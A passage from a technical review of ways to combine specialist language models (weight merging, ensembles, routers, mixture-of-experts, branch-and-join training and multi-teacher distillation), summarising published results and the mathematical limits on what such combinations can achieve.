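The loss of mathematical skill was gradual. On MATH-500, the best mathematics specialist scored 0.468 by itself and 0.406 after merging with one other specialist. Adding the remaining three one at a time lowered the score to 0.388, 0.300 and 0.272. This is roughly what one would expect if the merge keeps a smaller share of that specialist's changes each time. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B did worse. Its best specialist scored 0.274, but its five-way merge scored 0.070, below the single specialists' average of 0.082.

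Averaging across all the tests hides these losses. For Llama 3.1 8B, mean accuracy rose from 0.411 with one specialist to 0.456 with three and 0.469 with five. For the 3B model, it rose from 0.375 to 0.386 with two specialists and then barely changed. Wang and colleagues explain that benchmark scores can stop improving before the loss does because the scores are sparser and noisier and often depend on a threshold. If the probability a model gives the correct answer rises from 10% to 30%, its loss on that answer falls sharply, but it may still answer incorrectly.

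Yadav and colleagues compared merged models with matching specialists more systematically. They trained specialists in eight kinds of language task from Google's PaLM-2 models, at four sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters, and ran 384 merging experiments. They divided the merged model's score on each task by the score of the specialist trained for it, so 1 means the merged model did as well as the specialist. With specialists trained from the plain 8B base, the average fell from 0.66 for merges of two to 0.39 for merges of eight. When the base had first been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow instructions in general, the averages were 0.91 and 0.86. Larger models also lost less. Merging therefore preserved more of the specialists' skills when they shared a strong base, and the best merges came close to the specialists but did not generally match them.

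Yadav and colleagues tested merged models on tasks for which nobody had trained a specialist: completing sentences, judging whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. The merged models usually did better than their base. With instruction-tuned bases of 24B or more, merges of more than six specialists also beat a single model trained on all eight kinds of task together. Yadav and colleagues suggest that combining several specialists reduces noise, which fits the averaging theory. These results are evidence that merging can broaden a model, but only weak evidence that the model acquires new abilities, because the tests are short exercises close to the training tasks and the base could already attempt them.

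A merged model can beat a specialist in the specialist's own field when the tasks are close enough. In *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged pairs of science specialists trained from Llama 3.1 8B. Merging the physics and chemistry specialists raised the score for writing titles of physics texts from 54.9 to 56.2, and of chemistry texts from 58.5 to 61.1. The tasks took the same form in every field, so practice on physics titles may have helped with chemistry titles. But merging two physics specialists raised the physics score to 56.1, nearly as much as merging physics with chemistry. Most of the gain on physics titles may therefore have come from averaging two models, regardless of the field the second was trained in.

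### Limits on how many models can be merged

Wang, Xu and colleagues set out to explain why merging stops paying off after a few models. They assume that the specialists' weight changes have equal variance σ² and that any two specialists have the same correlation ρ. With equal weights, their formula for the variance of the merged weights becomes

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The second part shrinks as 1/k, as in the merging law, while the first part stays the same however many specialists are added. If ρ is 0.25, two specialists reduce the variance to 62.5% of its original value and ten reduce it to 32.5%, but no number of specialists can reduce it below 25%. Highly correlated specialists reach their limit sooner because each added model mostly repeats changes already present in the others.

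The formula describes the spread of weights, so experiments are needed to connect it with performance. In the 2025 preprint, Wang, Xu and colleagues merged up to ten specialists trained from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using GENOME, a method that searches for good combinations by imitating evolution. Accuracy on a test of common-sense questions rose from 64.5% with two specialists to 71.1% with six, then fell to 69.9% with ten. On competition mathematics, it rose from 11.8% to 15.8% with four and was 15.4% with ten. Repeated runs varied by about one percentage point, so these results show a plateau more clearly than a decline.

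The version published in 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues' *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, extends the tests from 12 benchmarks to 19 and concludes that limited room in the space of weights strictly constrains successful merging. But the limit depends on the method. In the preprint, they reshaped the distribution of the merged weights to include more extreme values, and performance on several tasks then kept improving with more specialists. They trained all their specialists with LoRA, which confines changes in the weights to a small number of directions, and they caution that specialists made by changing all the weights may behave differently.

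Making each specialist better does not necessarily improve the merged model either. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compares merges of specialists given different amounts of training. In language tasks, extending training from 256 steps to 2,048 raised the specialists' own accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the merged models by at least 2.4%, whatever the merging method. The same happened with image models, and with language models from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Longer training generally moves a specialist's weights further from the base model's. In the merging law's terms, that could increase the disagreement between task vectors faster than it improves their mean.

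This is a problem for anyone hoping to reach very high ability by merging, because the most valuable specialists to combine may also be the hardest. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by holding the training recipe constant. They note that the fitted floor and tail should change with the amount of training or the quality of the specialists.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that some sets of specialists collapse in performance under every merging method researchers tried. Whether two models merge well also depends on the method. When researchers looked for properties that predict success, the lists for different methods overlapped by only 46.7%, and whether a property helped or hurt was consistent across methods only 55.3% of the time. A developer usually has one particular set to merge, and that set can fail badly even when the average over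 many sets is smooth.

Inspecting the weights alone cannot rule out such failures in advance. *Scalable Model Merging with Progressive Layer-Wise Distillation* proves that any merging algorithm that uses no domain data can perform arbitrarily badly in the worst case. Intuitively, two specialists may differ by the same amount in two weights, one crucial and one irrelevant, and it is impossible to tell which is which from the weights' values alone. A modest amount of domain data can settle this, but requiring it makes merging less appealing to people who cannot share their data.

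### Why the models need a common base

Averaging a weight across two models makes sense only if it has the same function in both. Specialists trained from one base usually meet this condition because they start with the same weights and training changes them only slightly. Two networks trained from scratch may not meet it, even if they behave identically.

A tiny network with two internal units can compute x − y from the inputs x and y. In one copy, the first unit carries x, the second carries y, and the output subtracts the second from the first. In another copy, the units and their output weights are swapped, so it also returns x − y for every input. Averaging the two copies' weights produces two identical units, each carrying (x + y)/2, and output weights of zero, so the merged network always returns zero.

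The units of a large network can be rearranged in vastly more ways than those of a small one without changing what the network computes. Yadav and colleagues review experiments in which networks that shared part of their training could be averaged safely, but naively averaging networks trained entirely separately caused a catastrophic loss of accuracy. Some researchers have developed ways to match corresponding units before merging, which can help with networks of the same design. Plain averaging still requires the models to have the same number and arrangement of weights, so nobody can average a 7B biology model with a 72B law model.

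The theory behind the merging law also needs a common base because its quadratic approximation is reliable only over short distances, so it treats every specialist as a small step from the same starting point. Developers who want to merge their specialists must therefore agree on a base before training them, and that base's loss floor then limits the merged model.

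## Ensembles, routers and mixtures of experts

Merging keeps only part of what each specialist learned, while ensembles and routers keep every specialist intact. Keeping them all takes more memory and, for an ensemble, more computation on every token. But a mixture of specialists is mathematically guaranteed to predict any text almost as well as the best specialist in it.

### What a mixture guarantees

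A specialist gives a whole text some probability, which is the product of the probabilities it gives the tokens. A mixture of n specialists gives the text a weighted average of theirs, with positive weights that add up to 1:

P(text) = w₁P₁(text) + w₂P₂(text) + … + wₙPₙ(text)

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term wⱼPⱼ(text). Taking negative logarithms turns this into a statement about loss:

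total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of specialist j + ln(1/wⱼ)

This is true for every specialist, including the best one for the text. With nine equally weighted specialists, the penalty is at most ln 9, or about 2.2 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Over a text of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.002 nats per token, far less than the gains of several hundredths that Wang and colleagues got from merging. The penalty also grows slowly with the number of specialists, so for the imaginary system of 1,000 specialists it would be at most 6.9 nats, or 0.007 per token.

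The mixture predicts one token at a time. After each token, it multiplies every specialist's weight by the probability that specialist gave the token, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a biology specialist gives each correct token in a paper a probability of 0.5 and a law specialist gives each one 0.25. If they start with equal weights, the biology specialist has 97% of the weight after five tokens and 99.9% after ten, without anyone labeling the text as biology. Without these updates, nine equally weighted specialists would each stay at 1/9, and the penalty could be as high as 2.2 nats on every token.

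The mixture also never gives a text a higher probability than the best specialist for that text does, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. It can beat every specialist only over a collection, such as a library of biology papers and contracts, in which different specialists are best on different texts. Resetting the weights at every paragraph would let the mixture adapt to a document that moves from law to statistics, though each reset could add as much as 2.2 nats to the loss. Even then, no token could get a higher probability than its best specialist gave it. If all nine specialists give the next line of a proof a probability of one in a million or less, so does the mixture. The guarantee therefore covers the range of texts that the specialists handle well between them, but not problems on which every specialist is weak.

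### Disagreement and shared errors

Averaging can also do better than every member, if the members make different mistakes. Suppose the correct value of some quantity is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. The average prediction is 11, and its squared error is only 1. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby worked out the general rule in the 1990s:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − mean squared distance of the members from their average

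Here both predictions are 3 away from the average, so the rule gives 10 − 9 = 1. If the models had predicted 13 and 15, the rule would give 17 − 1 = 16. The average would be barely better than a typical member because both models erred in the same direction.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use a version of this rule for cross-entropy loss:

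average loss of the members = loss of the pooled prediction + spread

The spread measures how much the members disagree. The rule holds exactly, and the spread depends only on the predictions, when pooling averages the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. For example, suppose three tokens are possible, and models A and B both give the correct one a probability of 0.4. Model A gives one wrong token 0.5 and the other 0.1, and model B does the opposite, so each model's top choice is wrong. Pooling raises the correct token's probability to 0.472 and makes it the top choice. The loss falls from 0.916 to 0.750, and the difference of 0.166 is the spread. If both models had given 0.5 to the same wrong token, pooling would have changed nothing.

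Adding members cannot remove the errors that they share. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, analyse simplified models trained on the same data and measured by squared error. For k members, the formula is

ensemble error = C + (S − C)/k

S is one member's expected squared error, and C is the expected product of two members' errors on the same input. If S is 1 and C is 0.6, an ensemble of two has an expected squared error of 0.8, an ensemble of ten has 0.64, and no ensemble, however large, gets below 0.6. The formula has the same form as the one for the variance of merged weights, but here the prediction error itself levels off.

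### How the loss falls as an ensemble grows

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They asked how low the loss could go if a developer had unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of web text. The developer could train an ever larger model, with enough regularisation (a penalty on large weights) to stop it from memorising the text, or train many models of 300 million parameters each and average the logarithms of their predictions. In both cases the reducible loss (the part above a fitted floor) fell roughly in inverse proportion to the model's size or the number of models, but the two floors differed.

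| What grows without limit | Estimated floor |
|---|---|
| Size of one model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300M models | 3.34 |
| Number of 300M models, with training settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 |
| Both the number of models and their size | 3.17 |

A single 300M model had a loss of 3.57. An ensemble of three such models had a loss below 3.43, the lowest the fit predicts for a single model of any size. But ensembles of 150M models had a loss floor above 3.43, so adding more models did not make up for their small size.

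Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage with 100 million tokens of text. Four models together had a loss 0.16 lower than one model twice as wide, for about the same training compute. When developers repeat a small body of text during training, a single model starts to learn chance patterns in it. The patterns learned differ from one training run to the next, so averaging the models' outputs removes much of this noise.

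These results support the premise that adding models lowers loss predictably, but the models were not specialists. Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained every member on the same text, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. Their ensembles used limited data more efficiently but added no new field of knowledge. They estimated that the recipe that increased both the number and size of models needed about a fifth as much data as the standard recipe to reach the same loss. When they extrapolated to unlimited data, all the recipes approached nearly the same minimum loss, between 1.89 and 1.96. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens.

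Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, working mostly with existing open models, found that disagreement shrinks as models grow, but more slowly than the reducible loss. For the Pythia family, their fits imply that making the models ten times larger lowers disagreement by about 27% and the reducible loss by about 36%. Ensembling would then recover a larger share of the remaining reducible loss as models grow.

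They also found that members disagree less the longer they share training before branching. Averaging specialists' weights requires a common base, but the more training the specialists share, the more errors they are likely to have in common. The models in that experiment differed only in data order after branching, so specialists trained on different subjects may well stay more diverse.

### Different models, same mistakes

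Combining models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after allowing for company and design, so the mistakes that remain seem to become more alike as models improve.

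A panel of models can consequently have far fewer independent votes than members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models. The standard formula for the effective number of independent votes gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

and with the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also gives the number of items on which all nine were wrong, which was 51 out of about 1,000. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one.

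Majority voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting gives no way to tell which one. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A system that gives one of its members' answers, whether it votes, routes or tries a cheap model first, cannot be right on a question that every member gets wrong (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). Chen measured this limit on accuracy with up to 67 models, including leading ones from mid-2026.

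| | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate science, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| At least one model right | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |

The science result may overstate the benefit of combining models, because with 52 models and a few options per question, some model will often be right by luck. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions without the options, every model was wrong on ten of them. The exact ceilings are uncertain, since there were only 17 mathematics problems and five programming problems that every model got wrong.

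To find this ceiling, a developer has to count the questions that every model in the pool fails, because the correlations between pairs of models do not determine it. Suppose that, out of four questions, model A fails questions 1 and 2, B fails 1 and 3, and C fails 1 and 4. Each model is right half the time, and each pair shares exactly one failure. All three fail question 1, so the ceiling is 75%. If C instead fails questions 2 and 3, each model is still right half the time and each pair still shares one failure, but no question is failed by all three, so the ceiling is 100%.

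### Choosing the right specialist

Reaching the ceiling would require a router that always picks a model with the right answer. Chen trained three routers on a mixture of benchmarks to choose among 15 general models. The best router scored 90.6%, while always using the top model scored 90.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. The other two routers did worse than the top model. Chen also gave a language model each question with a description of every model's strengths, and it sent every question to the same model. Apparently a question contains little information about which of several good generalists will answer it correctly.

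The subject of a question is much easier to recognise, so routing has better prospects with specialists. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide a comparison in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, although they set out to test another method. In a "mixture of agents", several models answer a question and another model combines their answers into one. That model can write something new, so Chen's ceiling does not apply to it. Li, Lin and colleagues tested three models of modest size on benchmarks for general knowledge, code and mathematics, with each model strongest in one of these fields. The row for single answers from the matching specialist averages the three specialists' scores in their own fields.

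| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Code specialist for everything, one answer | 54.7 |
| Code specialist for everything, six answers combined | 59.7 |
| Best of 13 mixtures of specialists, six answers combined | 60.0 |
| Matching specialist for each benchmark, one answer | 61.7 |
| Matching specialist for each benchmark, six answers combined | 62.7 |

One answer from the right specialist was better than six answers from the best mixture. Mixing specialists was only slightly better than repeatedly asking the one with the highest overall average. Most of the benefit came from knowing which specialist to ask, which in this test could be determined from the benchmark's name.

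Combining answers from six general models again worked less well than combining repeated answers from the best one. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses to instructions with GPT-4's, the best model alone won 53.1% of the time. Combining one answer from each of the six models raised this to 59.1%, but combining six answers from the best model raised it to 65.7%. Li, Lin and colleagues found that diversity and quality both help, but that performance is more sensitive to quality. Adding a weaker model for variety therefore often lowers performance. But when Chen chose six models of similar accuracy, a diverse group beat repeated answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

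### Inside a mixture-of-experts model

Mixture-of-experts models are the most successful systems with components called experts. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts. For each token, the router picks a few experts, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the router's scores. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a fraction of them, called the active parameters, on any one token.

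Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted one formula to both mixture-of-experts models and ordinary "dense" models, which use all their weights on every token:

L = a × Ê^δ × N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b × Ê^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Ê is an adjusted expert count that levels off when there are very many experts. The other letters are fitted constants, and the exponents on N and D are negative, so the first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. For any fixed number of experts, the formula reduces to the familiar law for dense models, with one term for size, one for data, and a floor c.

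The fit, based on 270 models with up to 5 billion parameters, predicts that adding experts always lowers the loss for a given amount of training compute if the developer also adjusts the model's size and the amount of data. With 10²¹ training operations, the best dense model would have 5.7 billion parameters and train on 29 billion tokens. The best model with 16 experts would have 3.3 billion active parameters and train on 51 billion tokens. The model with experts would need more memory but less computation per token.

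This law assumes that adding experts does not lower the loss floor, c. Ludziejewski and colleagues kept c the same for every number of experts because they took it to be the unpredictability of the text itself. Their results show that adding experts makes training more efficient, but not whether it changes the best achievable loss. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions in which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants and not its exponents. The efficiency gain would then be the same factor at every scale.

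The experts are also not much like human specialists such as biologists or lawyers. Researchers have long disagreed about whether experts specialise in subjects or in surface features such as punctuation and word forms. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that most perform narrow operations, often within a particular kind of text. Experts in early layers tend to process parts of words, those in middle layers grammar, and those in later layers domain knowledge or formatting. A few resemble subject specialists, such as one that responds to legal and patent citations.

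*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines individual neurons inside experts and finds that one expert usually serves several domains. In the OLMoE model, the neurons selected for different domains overlapped by 24%. The overlap rose to 48% when the comparison included only tokens that occurred in every domain. Much of the apparent specialisation by domain therefore reflects differences in vocabulary, although the same word still activated partly different neurons in different domains.

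The success of mixture-of-experts models is weak evidence that separately trained specialists will combine well. Developers normally train the experts, the router and the attention layers together on one broad corpus, and often penalise the router for sending too many tokens to the same expert. The experts adapt to one another from the start, and none can generate text on its own. Adding experts increases the model's capacity, but its range of knowledge still comes from the corpus. Models whose parts were trained separately provide better evidence.

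### Training specialists apart and joining them later

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) used half their compute to train one language model on a broad mixture of text. They then made eight copies and trained each independently on one domain, such as US court opinions. To predict a new text, they weighted each specialist's predictions by how well it had predicted the text so far, much like the updating mixture described above.

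The largest specialists had 1.3 billion parameters each. Their ensemble reached an average perplexity of 14.6 across 16 domains, against 16.3 for a single model of that size trained on all the data with the same total compute. On eight domains that none of the specialists had trained on, the ensemble's perplexity was 16.3, against 18.4 for the single model. The ensemble had eight times as many parameters to store, but these cannot explain the whole gain, because ensembles trained on random slices of the data did not perform well. With 64 domains, the ensemble matched a single 1.3B model trained with 2.5 times as much compute.

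*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) turns such specialists into one mixture-of-experts model. It uses their feed-forward networks as the experts, averages their attention layers, and trains the combined model further on all the data so that the router learns to choose between the experts. Whoever does this further training needs access to every specialist's data.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *FlexOlmo*. Each data owner receives the same public model and trains a new expert alongside a frozen copy of that model's feed-forward network. Training every expert to work with the same frozen network also indirectly trains the experts to work with one another. Each owner also trains the part of the router that recognises their own domain. Combining these parts joins the experts, and a short round of router training on public data can follow. Shi and colleagues compared the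 result with several alternatives, using specialists in mathematics, code and educational text.

| | Average of eight groups of tests | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Matching specialist | – | 50.4 | 22.4 |
| Weighted average of the weights | 42.2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Mixture of experts trained jointly, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
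| Mixture of experts trained jointly, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo slightly outperformed joint training for the same training compute, but scored 3.7 points below a joint model trained on all the data with twice the compute. It kept the mathematics specialist's full score but lost nearly a quarter of the code specialist's. On general-knowledge questions and school and university entrance exams, it beat each of its members, so it did more than switch between them.

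Branch-Train-Merge's low score in mathematics shows that the mixture guarantee can be of little use for answering questions. Shi and colleagues weighted the models by how well they predicted the question, but the model that best predicts a question's wording may not be the best at solving it. Choosing a single specialist per question was also unreliable. The same specialists scored 41.5 in mathematics with one language model as the router and 21.5 with another.

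Joining also works less well when the experts have not been prepared for it. FlexOlmo's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 without the step that trains the experts to work with the common anchor (both scores are from before the optional router training). These results therefore do not extend to existing specialists that were not trained to be joined.

FlexOlmo's experts learned by predicting text. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to post-training, including reinforcement learning. They found that freezing all the shared layers, as Shi and colleagues did, no longer worked, so their method, BAR, lets those layers change in the later stages of training and averages them afterwards. They started from a general model with 7 billion parameters, added experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety, then trained the router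 on a small sample from every domain.

| | Initial model | Matching specialist | BAR | One model retrained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Knowledge | 28.5 | – | 28.4 | 27.0 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | – | 30.8 | 31.8 |
| Chat | 48.9 | – | 38.7 | 43.2 |
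| Average | 31.3 | – | 49.1 | 50.5 |

BAR scored within a point of each specialist in that specialist's own field, which merged models rarely do. When Morrison and colleagues averaged the weights of dense specialists that had been through the same long training, the overall score collapsed to 6.5. The retrained model was still slightly better than BAR overall and much better at code, even though it had one feed-forward network per layer and BAR had five. BAR's main advantage is that a developer can add or replace one expert without retraining the rest.

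Almost all of the improvement was in the four fields that had an expert. Knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, and chat got worse. The choice of training data is the more likely cause, because the retrained model shows the same pattern. One would also expect these results if joining experts did little more than add up their separate skills.

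## Whether a combined model can do what no specialist could

Most of the tests that Morrison and colleagues gave their combined model covered one field at a time. Testing whether it can use skills together requires a task that needs two skills, with each specialist having only one. The combined model has to solve problems that both specialists fail, because it could outscore them both just by sending each problem to the right specialist. If one specialist solves 20 problems out of 100 and the other solves a different 15, a perfect router would solve 35 without combining their skills.

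### Mathematics in Japanese

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, merged a Japanese-language model with two English-language mathematics models. All three came from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The test was 250 school mathematics problems in Japanese. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

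| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (the base) | 2.0 | 55.7 |
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (mathematics) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| All three merged | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| The merge, with layers from Shisa Gamma added | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The merged model scored 22 points higher than its best parent, and it solved some problems that none of its three parents solved. Akiba and colleagues found this by comparing the models problem by problem. The total scores alone could not have shown it, because parents that solved entirely different problems would have solved 58% between them, more than the merged model did.

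A mathematics model got no credit for a right answer if it explained it in English, so part of the gain may come from getting a model that could already do the sums to explain them in Japanese. That makes the result a little less striking, but some of the published examples require some knowledge of Japanese culture as well as arithmetic.

The merge also needed examples of the joint task. A search program tried 1,000 settings on 1,069 other Japanese mathematics problems and kept the best. For each of the three parents, it adjusted how much weight to give the task vector and what share of the changes to keep. Without the search, one standard merging method scored 35.2 and another scored 4.4. Six numbers can hold almost no mathematics or Japanese, so the skills must have come from the parents, but the search found a mixture that preserved them by testing on problems that required both. Training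 the parents directly on the same problems worked less well, scoring 43.2 at best.

The best mixture was far from a plain average, since the parents' weights added up to nearly 2 instead of 1. The search also handled irrelevant specialists imperfectly, and in a similar merge, adding eight of them lowered the score from 50.0 to 40.8.

### Word problems solved with code

In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) for Llama-7b, one on mathematics problems and one on code. They merged the adapters by learning, from a small sample of the two original datasets, how much of each adapter to use in every layer. They did not tune the mixture on the joint task, GSM-Hard, which consists of school word problems with awkwardly large numbers. The model has to work out the method and write a program that calculates the answer.

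| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base | 5.9% |
| Code adapter | 8.0% |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.2% |
| Both adapters merged | 21.1% |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8% |

The mathematics adapter added 8.3 points to the base's score and the code adapter added 2.1, so if each still solved everything the base could, together they covered at most 16.3% of the problems. The merged model solved 21.1%, and Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that about 5% of the problems required both skills together. Without that assumption, the adapters could have covered up to 22.2% by solving entirely different problems, so the totals are strong evidence that the merged model used both skills together, but they don't prove it.

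Merging also beat training one model on both datasets, but partly because the jointly trained model did not always write a program when asked. The merged models did so more than 99% of the time.

The advantage disappeared when Prabhakar and colleagues merged three adapters, each trained on a different prompt format. Every merging method did worse than training one adapter on all the data. Handling a prompt format is a very limited skill, but they suggest mixing the data is still the best strategy when a task needs many skills. The combined systems that people hope will become general would need far more than three components.

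### Why one model might learn combinations it never saw

A single model trained on broad text can learn combinations of skills that its training data does not contain. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that understanding a short text takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list. For example, to understand that councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", a reader has to work out who "they" are, understand the word "because", and know something about demonstrations.

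They also assume that a model's mistakes on simple comprehension questions track its excess loss, which is the part of the loss above the text's own unpredictability. A model with low excess loss therefore fails on few texts. Because each text's skills are chosen at random, such a model cannot fail on a large share of the texts for very many skills. If each text needs 16 skills and the model fails on 10% of texts, their formula guarantees that, for at least 80% of the skills, the model fails on no more than a quarter of the texts that need that skill.

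The argument for single skills extends to pairs. Suppose a larger model halves the failure rate to 5%. If the texts are then joined two by two at random, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a failure. Each joined text needs 32 skills, which can be treated as 16 random pairs. The smaller model had the same 10% failure rate on texts that needed 16 single skills, so the larger model gets the same guarantee for pairs.

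Under a typical scaling law, making the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss. The first tenfold increase makes the model competent at pairs of skills, the second at groups of four, and the third at groups of eight. With 10,000 skills, there are far more groups of eight than tokens in any training corpus, so the model cannot have seen most of them.

The proof uses only the model's excess loss on text that mixes skills at random, so a merged or distilled model with the same excess loss on that text would get the same guarantee. But specialists usually learn from text in separate fields. Suppose there are 50 skills in biology and 50 in law, and no text uses both. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of skills, 2,500 combine biology with law, and low loss on biology texts and on law texts guarantees nothing about those 2,500 pairs. The merging law has this gap because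 its losses are measured on held-out text from each domain separately.

Arora and Goyal allow for separate bodies of text, such as science and finance, that draw on the same list of skills. But they say their theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each body. The theory also does not cover text unlike the training data. Taken at face value, it is a reason to train one model on text that mixes fields, or at least to measure a combined model's loss on such text.

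### SKILL-MIX

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turns the idea into a test. A program picks a topic and several skills at random from lists of about 100 each, then asks a model to write a few sentences on that topic using all the skills. One prompt asks for at most two sentences about sewing that include a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own. The table shows the share of combinations on which a model earned full marks in at least one of three attempts.

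| Number of skills | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 52% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 4% | – |
| 6 | 29% | – | – |

These models are now old, but the argument about novelty still applies. In a stricter version of the test, which excluded common skills, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of combinations of five skills and 8% of combinations of six. From the frequency of the skills and topics in a large web corpus, Yu and colleagues estimated that the training text could have contained at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones. GPT-4 must therefore have produced some combinations it had never seen. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, and they checked this assumption only for pairs of skills.

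SKILL-MIX tested only single models trained on broad text, so its results support that approach but don't show whether combining separate models would work. They also show why ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing whether a model can use skills together. Tigerbot-70B ranked above Llama 2 70B on a popular leaderboard, but did worse on SKILL-MIX than the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Merging could similarly raise a model's average benchmark score without improving its ability to use skills together.

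### Specialists as teachers

Several developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, now combine specialists by distillation. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company DeepSeek-AI describes a process with four steps:

1. Train a separate specialist for each domain from the same base, using reinforcement learning. There were specialists for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks (multi-step jobs using tools), agentic coding and agentic search, as well as for writing and general question-answering.
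2. Have each specialist write training examples for its own domain.
3. Train one model on all the examples.
4. Give that model further reinforcement learning on reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences together.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the combined model was "only marginally below" the specialists after the third step, and that the fourth step effectively eliminated the difference. The paper gives no figures for either claim.

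Later models mostly use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and a teacher grades every token. The grade is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the grade is +0.59 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.1, the grade is −1.61 and training makes it less likely. The student thus gets feedback on its own mistakes, and on every token instead of once per answer.

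With several teachers, each prompt goes to the teacher for its domain. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes expert teachers in mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and instruction-following, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts DeepSeek-V4's total at more than ten. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven teachers, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve. Adding teachers does not increase the grading work, because only one teacher grades each answer.

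Students can keep most of what their teachers learned. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a student that matched or beat the strongest teacher in most domains. In *Open-MOPD* (2026), a student with three teachers initially fell 3.50 points short of them, mainly because domains with longer answers or larger grades received more of the training. Better balancing reduced the gap to 0.31. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, in which feedback on following instructions outweighed feedback on mathematics. Before correction, the student with several teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist.

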